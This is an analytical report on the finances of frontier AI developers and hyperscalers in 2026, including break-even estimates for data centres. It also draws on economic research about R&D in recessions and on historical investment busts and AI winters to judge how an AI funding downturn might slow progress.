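These figures are consistent with the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If Anthropic spent only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year would be about $29 billion, 3.9 times its 2025 total.

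Headlines often gave a far larger loss. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic did not spend this money. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out, according to Mowshowitz.

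Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 47%, to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. That compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic paid much more for it than under its long contracts. If its price had been about 11% lower, Anthropic would not have made a loss. But The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quoted the company as expecting to use more short-term compute in the near term.

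Tom's Hardware calculated that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it fell to about $1.72. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, especially because some of the new compute went into research that may earn money later.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that ran Claude for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced this to 66 cents, most of which went to research. A developer in this position could survive a loss of outside funding by training less, but its progress would slow.

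### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI had not published comparable accounts. Journalists obtained its audited statement for 2025, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that it showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. This fits testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Epoch AI, he put the compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the 2025 bill.

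Press reports about private companies deserve some caution. Epoch AI used reports of Anthropic's December 2025 projections to estimate the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. The prospectus later put total expenses at $12.65 billion and compute at $7.33 billion. Epoch's estimate for compute was only 7% too low, but its estimate for total expenses was 23% too low, perhaps partly because the two sources counted different costs.

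If investors had refused to cover any further losses, Anthropic could have eliminated its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 by cutting compute by 6%. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about $21 billion, more than its entire compute bill of roughly $17 billion. It probably paid some of its other costs in shares, which would have reduced its cash shortfall, but it could not have kept up its research without new money.

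Both companies' revenues have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimated their combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, which would leave a little under $40 billion for OpenAI, still less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute.

OpenAI also planned to keep expanding. Epoch AI reported an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data-centre capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years.

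Neither company can expand at its current pace for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate quadrupled every year, it would reach $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029, which is about 8% of US output.

### Commitments

Anthropic has already committed to paying for much of its future compute. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion by early November 2026. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months of the end of September and $447.5 billion before December 2030.

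Anthropic's compute payments in the first year are about equal to its annualised revenue. Later payments average roughly $116 billion a year until 2030. If compute continued to cost 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need $200 billion in annual revenue to cover these payments, about three times its current level.

Anthropic also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would last roughly two and a half years if revenue stayed at $68 billion a year. Leaving out the donation charge, its costs other than compute ran at about $23 billion a year, so it would have $45 billion of revenue left for compute. It would have to draw about $25 billion from savings in the first year and $71 billion a year after that. If revenue halved, the money would last about 20 months.

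Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much stricter, because it owes them at least $269 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity.

These minimums could help training continue during a downturn. If customers left, Anthropic would have to keep paying for chips it no longer needed to serve them, and research would be an obvious use for them. The same contracts would become dangerous once Anthropic's savings ran low, because it couldn't cut its costs in line with its income.

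So far lenders have accepted this kind of risk. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US data centres. Epoch AI identified almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan and found that Anthropic and its partners had arranged much of it before revenue surged in 2026. It concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. But these lenders agreed to the debt during a boom, and some had guarantees from larger companies.

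### What the hyperscalers can afford

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected 2026 capex at nearly $700 billion, including some spending to maintain existing systems and secure future sites and power. Epoch AI's figure of almost $1 trillion is an annual rate that it expected AI investment to approach during the year. When investment grows quickly, the total for a calendar year is lower than the annual rate reached by the end of it, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

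A company whose capital expenditure (capex) exceeds its operating cash flow, the cash its ordinary business brings in, must borrow, sell shares or assets, or use up savings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. On this projection, these companies, which for years could expand without outside finance, would need it for further growth unless their cash flow grew as fast as their capex.

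Companies would still build a lot if they returned to financing construction themselves. If their capex equaled operating cash flow and they then cut it to 70% of that level to satisfy nervous shareholders, the smaller budget would buy 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 times as much new compute as the year before, because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The stock of chips would keep growing by nearly the same amount, though by a falling percentage.

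### A break-even example

How much do AI companies have to earn to justify this investment? Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. If it lasts $L$ years, the yearly revenue needed to break even is

$$R = \frac{38/L + 0.9}{m} \text{ billion dollars}$$

where $m$ is the share of revenue left after every cost except compute. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's other costs took 47% of its revenue, so its $m$ was 53%. If partner fees and marketing had been the only other costs, it would have been about 80%.

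| Lifetime of the data centre | m = 50% | m = 65% | m = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $27.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $17.0 billion |
| 5 years | $17.0 billion | $13.1 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 7 years | $12.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $7.9 billion |

The revenue needed varies more than threefold across the table. With $m$ at 50%, shortening the lifetime from five years to three adds $10 billion a year.

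Nobody knows the right lifetime yet. Chips can run for many years, but a working chip may earn too little once newer ones do the same job for less. If a data centre's revenue fell in line with the 30% yearly improvement in chips, it would drop by 23% a year. To recover the same total over five years at an $m$ of 50%, the owner would need almost $27 billion in the first year instead of $17 billion. In 2026, however, the shortage raised rents even for old chips. An end to the shortage would therefore help developers who rent chips, at the owners' expense.

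Buildings and power equipment outlast chips. If a third of the $38 billion went into things that last 15 years, the five-year figure at an $m$ of 50% would fall from $17.0 billion to $13.6 billion. But the table leaves out any return for investors. If they want 10% a year on their money, the $17.0 billion rises to $21.8 billion.

A company that rents its compute breaks even when each dollar of compute brings in $1/m$ dollars of revenue. Anthropic's $m$ was about 55% in the third quarter of 2026, so it needed $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute and earned $1.72. Without the donation charge, its $m$ would have been about 67%, and $1.50 would have been enough.

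Across the industry, $1 trillion of capex would pay for about 26 GW. With a five-year lifetime and an $m$ of 50%, this investment would require revenue of about $450 billion a year, more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026. Each further year of investment at that rate would add another $450 billion to the annual revenue required. If the two companies had to supply all of that revenue and theirs doubled every year, it would not reach the required level until the fifth year.

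They don't have to cover all of it, because Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and posts, and cloud companies sell computing power to thousands of other businesses. Revenue has also grown much faster than twofold so far. But the example shows that even healthy growth could mean several years of losses, so investors' patience matters as well as the final size of the market.

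### Cheaper models and the cost of the frontier

Although these numbers are large, AI keeps getting cheaper. In the best-known example, DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had taken 2.79 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at $2 per hour. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would cost $22 million to $112 million at the same hourly price and 25% utilisation. On that estimate, DeepSeek's run was 4 to 20 times cheaper. DeepSeek noted that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people compared it with the billions that American companies spend each year, which also pay for experiments, staff and serving customers. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of R&D compute as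 those of MiniMax and Z.ai, its total R&D compute cost was more like $25 million to $45 million.

The saving benefits anyone content with last year's capability, but frontier developers want the best model they can get. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective. The cost of a fixed capability then falls 3.9-fold a year. But if frontier developers also use four times as much compute each year, their effective compute grows twelvefold. They use the better algorithms to get a more capable model, not to save money, so their spending still roughly triples each year.

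Even if spending stopped growing, efficiency gains could still increase effective compute 3.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is 55% of the old pace, so a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every seven. This assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a flat budget would slow it too. With compute growing only 1.3-fold a year, progress would eventually settle at 19% of its old pace, and each doubling would take 21 months.

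Developers can't simply wait for others to pay for the expensive discoveries either. A company that copies a leader's methods still has to work out which ones matter and then train its own model, which might take three months. Epoch AI doubted that borrowed ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute. MiniMax and Z.ai follow the leaders, yet most of their R&D compute still goes into experiments. Some of the followers' savings depend directly on the leaders' spending. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges.

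Falling costs can make frontier models harder to finance, because competition forces developers to pass much of the saving on to customers. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a task cost about 40% less with its new Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, because the new model had a lower price and was more efficient. Revenue can keep rising if customers respond by using AI much more, which Axios described as the pattern up to April 2026. But if a developer stopped training new models, rivals would soon undercut it with similar models at a fraction of the price, so it has only a short time to earn back the cost of each model.

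## Statistical studies of research and innovation in recessions

Economists have two opposed theories of what happens to research in a recession. One goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought companies use bad years to reorganise and improve. When sales are weak, a company loses little output by moving an engineer from the production line to developing a new product, so research becomes cheaper. The other theory is that companies struggle to fund research in a recession. They pay for it long before it earns anything, so when profits fall and lenders grow cautious, they may have to drop projects they would rather continue.

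Research is countercyclical if it rises when the economy weakens, as Schumpeter's theory predicts. It is procyclical if it falls with the economy.

### A model with both effects

Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, combined the two theories in a small model. A company invests $k$ in ordinary equipment, which pays off this year, and $z$ in R&D, which pays off later. If it can borrow freely, its best choices are

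$$k = \frac{a}{d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z = \frac{p\,a + (1-p)\,a'}{c}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of sales this year, $a'$ is what it would be if conditions switched between good and bad, and $p$ is the probability that conditions stay as they are. The constants $d$ and $c$ describe how quickly costs rise. Equipment spending depends only on current sales, while R&D spending depends on the sales the company expects later.

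A company with limited credit also can't spend more on R&D than $\mu$ times what its equipment earns that year, so $z \le \mu a k$. The table assumes that $a$ is 0.9 in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, that conditions have a 70% chance of staying the same the next year, that $c$ and $d$ are 1, and that $\mu$ is 1.2. Spending in the good year is set to 100.

| | Good year | Bad year, free to borrow | Bad year, limited credit |
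|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 100 | 67 | 80 |
| R&D | 100 | 85 | 64 |
| R&D as a share of investment | 47% | 53% | 42% |

The company that can borrow cuts its R&D by only 15%, because sales may have recovered by the time the research pays off. Despite the cut, R&D becomes a larger share of its investment. The company with limited credit cuts R&D by 36%. It keeps more of its equipment spending because it needs the earnings to pay for research.

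### Why well-financed companies also cut research

Research by American companies mostly strengthens and weakens with the economy. In *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, Barlevy (2005) compared economic growth with industry's R&D spending and its number of researchers from 1954 to 2002. At least one of the two measures weakened in almost every recession, apart from those of the early 1980s.

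To test whether a lack of credit was the reason, he looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash, or with a net worth of at least $150 million. These companies could have afforded more research in recessions, but their R&D followed the economy even more closely than that of listed companies in general.

Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, proposed that companies are short-sighted because rivals learn from their inventions. An inventor earns most of the profit soon after discovery, before others build on the idea. Companies therefore gain more from making discoveries in a boom, when profits are high, even though research costs more then. Frontier AI fits this description unusually well, since open-weight models follow the best closed ones by only a few months. A developer that expects two weak years has less reason to finish an expensive model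 at the start of them.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. In Barlevy's results, when the output growth of a company's industry falls by one percentage point, R&D growth falls by between 0.21 and 0.92 points. *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* (van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues, 2018) applied his method to data on listed American companies from 1975 to 2002, which Fabrizio and Tsolmon had assembled for an earlier study. Fabrizio and Tsolmon had entered missing R&D figures as zeros, which created huge false jumps in spending. With the zeros removed, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 points.

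The lower estimates are partly due to some of the regressions adjusting for everything that affects all companies in the same year, which removes much of the effect of a national recession. Without that adjustment, van Ophem and colleagues' estimates were 0.13 and 0.36, depending on whether they also controlled for the companies' finances.

The correction weakened the evidence for Barlevy's explanation. Fabrizio and Tsolmon had found that R&D was more procyclical in industries where products become outdated quickly, as one would expect if companies rush to profit before rivals catch up. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the fullest version of the model. Dependence on outside finance made R&D more procyclical in some versions, but not in those that allowed each company its own growth trend. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2007) also discussed a shortage of cash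 as a possible cause, so Barlevy's result for rich companies has not settled the matter.

The effect of a recession on research also depends on what the research uses. *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004), an earlier version of Barlevy's article, discusses a theoretical result by Aghion and Saint-Paul that research should be procyclical if it uses manufactured goods instead of labour. A recession frees workers from production, but a company still has to buy laboratory equipment. Barlevy set this explanation aside because most R&D spending goes to staff, but in frontier AI most of it goes to compute.

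A developer can move its existing chips from serving customers to research, just as it can move workers. Anthropic used about 27% of its compute spending to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If customer use fell by half and Anthropic kept all its chips, it could move the idle ones to research, which would then have about 18% more compute. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic would normally add that much in six weeks. Schumpeter's effect therefore exists in AI, but it is small compared with the growth from new chips.

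### French companies with and without credit

Data on rich American companies show the effects of losing credit only indirectly. Aghion and colleagues used a more direct measure, French reports of missed payments. French banks must report within four business days when a company fails to pay a supplier, and other banks can see the report for a year. Companies with a reported missed payment received fewer and smaller bank loans the following year. The effect disappeared after two years, when the report was no longer visible.

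The study covers about 13,000 companies that invested in R&D at least once between 1993 and 2004. Half had about 30 employees or fewer. Around 7% had a payment incident in any given year, and a third had at least one during the period, so incidents were not confined to companies near bankruptcy.

On average, R&D made up about 5% of a company's investment. When sales fell by 10%, that share rose by 0.2 percentage points in the same year, another 0.2 the next year and 0.1 the year after. At companies with a recent payment incident, a 10% fall in sales in a bad year reduced the share by about 0.25 points. Good years did not bring a matching gain, so these companies did less research over the whole cycle.

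A rise in R&D's share of investment from 5% to 5.2% doesn't necessarily mean more research. If total investment falls by 10% at the same time, R&D spending still falls by about 6%. Aghion and colleagues therefore also examined the amount of R&D and found that credit had a similar effect. The published version, *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), reported that R&D was countercyclical at companies with enough credit and procyclical at those without.

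Bad management might lead a company both to miss payments and to cut research, without any effect from the banks. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The results held among companies still in the sample four years after the incident. They also appeared only in industries that depend on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security, although incidents were just as common in industries that depend less on outside finance.

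Sales and investment can also influence each other. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in exchange rates and foreign demand, which affect an exporter's sales but do not directly affect its research plans. With this method, the effect of limited credit was stronger, but the tendency of other companies to favour R&D in bad years was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that losing credit hurts research than that companies with credit protect it.

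### Venture capital and patents

New companies often have no profits and little that a bank would accept as security, so many depend on venture capital, which investment funds provide in exchange for shares. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched venture deals with 2.68 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2017.

In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by 30% and the money invested in them fell by 39%. The number of late-stage deals hardly changed. The money invested in late-stage deals appeared to fall considerably, but it varied so much that the fall was not statistically significant. The amount of money matters more for frontier developers, which raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, so the steady number of late-stage deals is weak reassurance.

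The patents also became less ambitious. Howell and colleagues measured how often venture-backed patents ranked in the top 1% of all patents filed in the same month. A patent counted as original if it drew on many fields, and as close to science if it cited many academic papers.

| Measure | Likelihood in normal times, compared with an average patent | Likelihood in recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Later citations | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
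| Originality | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Closeness to science | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

All of these declines came from early-stage companies. Howell and colleagues found that the same company's patents were no worse in bad years than in good ones. The change seems to have come from investors, who the researchers believe chose less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit. Investors also had to keep money for companies they had already backed. The share of deals in which the lead investor had backed the company before rose by 3.4 percentage points, or 15%.

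Two findings suggest that a smaller supply of money, and not only a shortage of good ideas to invest in, lowered patent quality in recessions. Early-stage companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not share the decline, even though they faced the same economy. Investors also did not shift from consumer goods to biotechnology, where demand depends less on the economy. The first finding is less clear than it looks, because investors may choose different companies at the top of a boom.

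Howell and colleagues also describe research by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) on companies that received their first venture funding in active markets. These companies were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents. Investors appear to fund riskier experiments in a boom. A downturn would then prevent many failures along with a few unusual successes, and could set back research on unconventional AI methods more than work on the next version of an established model.

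Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2020) studied the Great Depression, the longest downturn that economists have examined this way. They found that independent inventors, who were then a major source of patents, filed far fewer patents. In places with more financial distress, however, the remaining patents were better on average, and some inventors joined established companies. Researchers at a failed AI start-up could likewise continue their work at a richer company, though they would need chips from it as well as salaries.

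Some evidence also supports Schumpeter's theory. Howell and colleagues report that Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2019) found that listed companies shift from work with quick profits towards exploratory research in recessions. A company can cut its total research spending and still devote a larger share of it to new directions.

### Automation during recessions

In a recession, companies seem more willing to adopt existing technology than to invent new technology. Barlevy points to several studies, cited by Francois and Lloyd-Ellis (2003), which found that companies concentrate retraining, reorganisation and machine upgrades in downturns. He argues that installing a machine already on sale teaches a company's rivals nothing, so the company can choose to do it when the disruption costs least.

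Employment data support the same conclusion. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that nearly all losses of routine jobs in recent decades happened during downturns, and that the jobs did not return. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compared job advertisements across American cities after the 2007–2009 recession. Employers raised their skill requirements more in harder-hit cities, and those that did so also tended to invest more in equipment. Both patterns would be expected if employers used recessions to automate routine work.

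AI could spread in a similar way. A company that wants to cut costs can rent a model by the token without a bank loan. If a recession reduced existing customers' spending on AI by 20%, but new uses brought in another 50% of the original total, the developer's revenue would grow by 30%. If the developer spent a constant share of revenue on compute, and chips became 30% more cost-effective, its compute would grow 1.7-fold that year.

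This growth would be respectable in most industries, but it is far below fourfold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would eventually double about every ten and a half months. Higher revenue could keep developers solvent while the loss of investment slowed their progress.

Customers who automate to save money may also choose cheaper models. If they prefer an open-weight model that is a few months old, AI will spread through the economy without bringing in the money to develop the next frontier model. Layoffs could also reduce AI developers' revenue, since some companies pay for AI tools per employee.

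### How the findings apply to those who fund AI

The hyperscalers most resemble Barlevy's cash-rich companies. His evidence suggests that they would cut research somewhat in a recession even though they could afford not to. If their industry's output fell by 10% and R&D responded as strongly as in his highest estimate, R&D growth would fall by about nine percentage points. With the response of 0.36 that van Ophem and colleagues found, it would fall by less than four. Either fall would be small for companies whose investment has been growing by tens of percent a year.

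But these companies had become less like Barlevy's by 2026, because they were spending most of the cash they earned on capex. Data-centre spending may also react more strongly than R&D, because a company can postpone a building more easily than it can replace a research team.

Neoclouds depend on credit, as the French companies with payment incidents did, but they own a lot of physical property, which made French companies less vulnerable. Lenders can seize a neocloud's chips, but chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and their price could drop further if many neoclouds had to sell at once. A neocloud's failure would harm its lenders more than AI progress, since another company could buy the chips and keep them running. The largest effect would be a drop in new chip orders.

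The two bodies of evidence suggest different outcomes for developers that depend on new funding. Howell and colleagues found that late-stage companies held up well, as they had expected, because such companies are more likely to cover their own costs. The French companies that cut research most were short of credit and in industries that needed outside money or had little collateral. Anthropic, which nearly covered its costs in the third quarter of 2026, is closer to the late-stage companies. OpenAI looks more like a company that must keep raising money, given its much larger losses in 2025. A new developer without revenue would probably fare worst, as early-stage companies did in past recessions.

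Aysun, Guldi and colleagues (2023) found that when R&D is expensive to adjust, companies keep it steady and let employment vary more. Anthropic's minimum-payment contracts for compute could have the same effect, so in a mild recession the company might cut hiring and marketing before research.

Funding can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the developer. Howell and colleagues cite Townsend (2015), who found that after the dot-com collapse, venture investors with many technology holdings were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. A good AI developer could likewise lose funding because its investor had lost money elsewhere.

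### Where the comparison breaks down

Patents are a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. A developer may keep a better training method secret, and a patent does not record how well a model performs. Patent citations show how widely later inventors used an idea, but an AI company can advance by applying a known idea with ten times the compute. The French study uses R&D spending instead of patents, but includes only the part that companies record as an investment. That part excludes many researchers' wages and varies more than total R&D spending.

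The samples also contain few recessions. The United States had only five between 1976 and 2017, so the 2.68 million patents are not millions of independent tests of a recession's effects. Howell and colleagues left out each recession in turn and still found a drop in early-stage deals, so no single crisis explains it. But none of the five began with a collapse in AI spending, and only the 2001 telecommunications bust followed a comparable boom in technology investment.

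Frontier AI developers also depend on capital far more than any company in these studies did. A manufacturer can protect its research through a recession by keeping the research budget flat, but a frontier developer that did the same would see its compute grow only about 1.3-fold a year, as chips improved, instead of fourfold. The five recessions lasted 11 months on average. If a developer's spending stayed flat for that long and fourfold growth then resumed, it would end up about nine months behind its earlier path. Investors could hold back funding for longer than the recession, and every extra year of flat spending would add almost ten months to the delay.

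## Historical cases of investment busts, AI winters and technologies refused on moral grounds

Individual cases are more informative than averages over five US recessions about what happens when investors abandon a particular technology or people decide they don't want it, though each case has its peculiarities. The important points in each are why people cut back, how much and for how long, and whether the technology kept improving anyway.

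### British railways after 1847

British investors put £5 million into railways in 1844 and £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP, in 1847, as Odlyzko reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. By 1852 investment had fallen 78%, and it stayed near £10 million a year for the rest of the decade.

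| Year | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 2,045 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 1.4% | 10,433 | 2,530 |

Investors had overestimated how much traffic the new lines would carry. Revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848, and Odlyzko argues that investors should have recognized the danger from reliable figures available at the time. A financial panic in 1847 and a depression in 1848 made matters worse, but they don't explain why railway investment kept falling for two years after the economy was prosperous again in 1850.

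Britain's railway network grew throughout the bust. It expanded by 35% in 1848, faster than in the year of peak spending, because lines took several years to build. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but a finished line earned at least a small return, unlike an abandoned one. Five years after the peak, Britain had 86% more railway in service. Growth then slowed to about 4.5% a year, and revenue per mile did not regain its 1845 level until 1856.

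Chips are usually the largest part of a data centre's cost, so owners who had not yet paid for them would have less reason than railway shareholders did to finish what they had started building.

### Telecommunications after 2000

Telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, according to *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, a Business Times opinion article written in October 2026 while AI shares were falling. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States cost about $100 billion.

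During the boom, companies and analysts often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. By the late 1990s, it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the real one. Better equipment also let each fibre carry many more signals, so carriers needed fewer fibres than they had laid. In 2001, less than a tenth of the fibre in America was in use.

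WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and US carriers roughly halved their investment between 2000 and 2003. Internet use kept growing and eventually took up the unused fibre. As with the railways, investors mostly lost money on a network that continued to benefit its users.

AI chips would become obsolete sooner than fibre, leaving less time for demand to catch up. The Business Times estimates that newer chips make them uneconomic in two to five years. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* adds that cheap fibre helped new companies enter the market after 2000, but cheap three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge large companies that could still afford the latest ones.

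Even so, the stock of chips would shrink more slowly than their short lives suggest, because most of it is new. If purchases grew 2.5-fold a year and then stopped completely, and each chip was worth running for five years, about 85% of the computing power would still be in use after three years and 61% after four. If chips lasted only three years, 64% would remain after two years and nothing after three. A complete stop would also be much more severe than the falls in railway or telecommunications investment.

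### How fast the AI boom is building up

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared the AI boom with earlier ones in a 2026 note covered by Asianet Newsable. The table shows his figures for three American booms alongside the British railway figures.

| Boom | Total rise in yearly investment (points of GDP) | Speed (points of GDP per year) |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844 to 1847 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
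| US telecommunications, late 1990s | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| US housing, up to 2005 | 2.2 | 0.5 at its fastest |
| US hyperscalers, 2023 to 2027 | 2.5 | 0.85 |

Slok's figure for AI is partly a forecast. It matches the rise analysts expected in hyperscalers' capital expenditure, from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027. Between 2023 and 2025, this spending rose by 0.4 percentage points of GDP a year, slightly slower than housing at its fastest. The AI boom is therefore the fastest of the American booms only if companies carry out their plans. Railway investment in the 1840s rose more than twice as fast as AI investment would under those plans.

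Slok warned that AI spending could fall about as quickly as it rose. Housing investment fell faster than it had risen, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, or more than one percentage point a year. Railway investment fell by 1.6 points a year between 1847 and 1850, somewhat more slowly than it had risen.

If AI spending fell from 3.1% of GDP by 0.85 points a year, it would be back at 1.4% after two years, a cut of 55%. If chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year and the economy stayed the same size, companies would buy 94% as much new computing power in the first year as they did at the peak, and 76% as much in the second.

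### Chips during the recessions of 2001 and 2008

That calculation assumes that chips keep improving in a downturn. They did in both recessions that followed these American booms, even though worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and about 9% in 2009.

Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 57 million transistors in early 2001 and 222 million in April 2004. The number rose from 681 million in November 2006 to about 3 billion in March 2010. In both periods it doubled about every 19 months. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to performance, but other evidence shows similar progress. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu found steady gains in energy efficiency across both recessions, and Intel kept introducing new manufacturing processes roughly every two years.

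Chipmakers had strong reasons not to pause investment. Each new generation of chips takes years to develop, and a company that skips one may lose its customers to a rival. In February 2009, in the middle of the recession, Intel announced it would spend $7 billion on American factories for its next manufacturing process.

The most important break in chip progress that decade came while the economy was growing. Around 2004, clock speeds largely stopped rising because processors produced too much heat, and manufacturers began putting several cores on each chip instead.

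An AI bust would be harder on chipmakers than the downturns of 2001 and 2008. Back then, they sold mainly to makers of computers, phones and games consoles, and no single use paid for most of their research. Nvidia now depends heavily on data centres. It could probably afford to develop another generation or two of chips from savings, but after several bad years it might design new ones less often.

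### The first AI winter

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. The first came in the 1970s, when governments were the main funders.

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised. Many programs worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively with problem size. The council then cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups.

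American funding had begun to shrink earlier. A government committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the federal government then cut most of its funding for it. In 1969, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, DARPA, had given AI laboratories great freedom until then, but in the 1970s it increasingly demanded specific applications.

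A recession is unlikely to have caused these decisions. The report on translation appeared during a long expansion. Congress acted just before the mild recession of 1970, and Lighthill wrote his survey before the oil crisis of October 1973. The severe recession that followed may have made it harder to restore the funding.

The British winter lasted about ten years, until the government started the Alvey programme of computer research in 1983, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious AI project. Technical work had continued with other funding. At Stanford, for example, researchers supported by the US National Institutes of Health developed MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infections using several hundred hand-written rules. Such programs, called expert systems, became the basis of the next AI boom.

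### The second AI winter

In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems to do jobs such as choosing the parts for a computer order. Many ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run the same software for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, followed in 1993. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers because they were costly to keep up to date and could fail badly on cases their rules did not cover. DARPA had increased its AI spending in 1983 but cut it deeply after its computing office changed leadership in 1987.

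The US economy grew throughout this collapse. Share prices crashed in October 1987, but the next recession did not begin until July 1990. Disappointing products and cheaper alternatives explain the second winter much better than the state of the economy does.

Businesses avoided the name "AI" for years afterwards, but some of the research advanced quickly. In 1989, researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to read handwritten postcodes. The methods that lost money were mostly different from the ones that later succeeded, so an AI winter could end the dominance of one approach without stopping the field.

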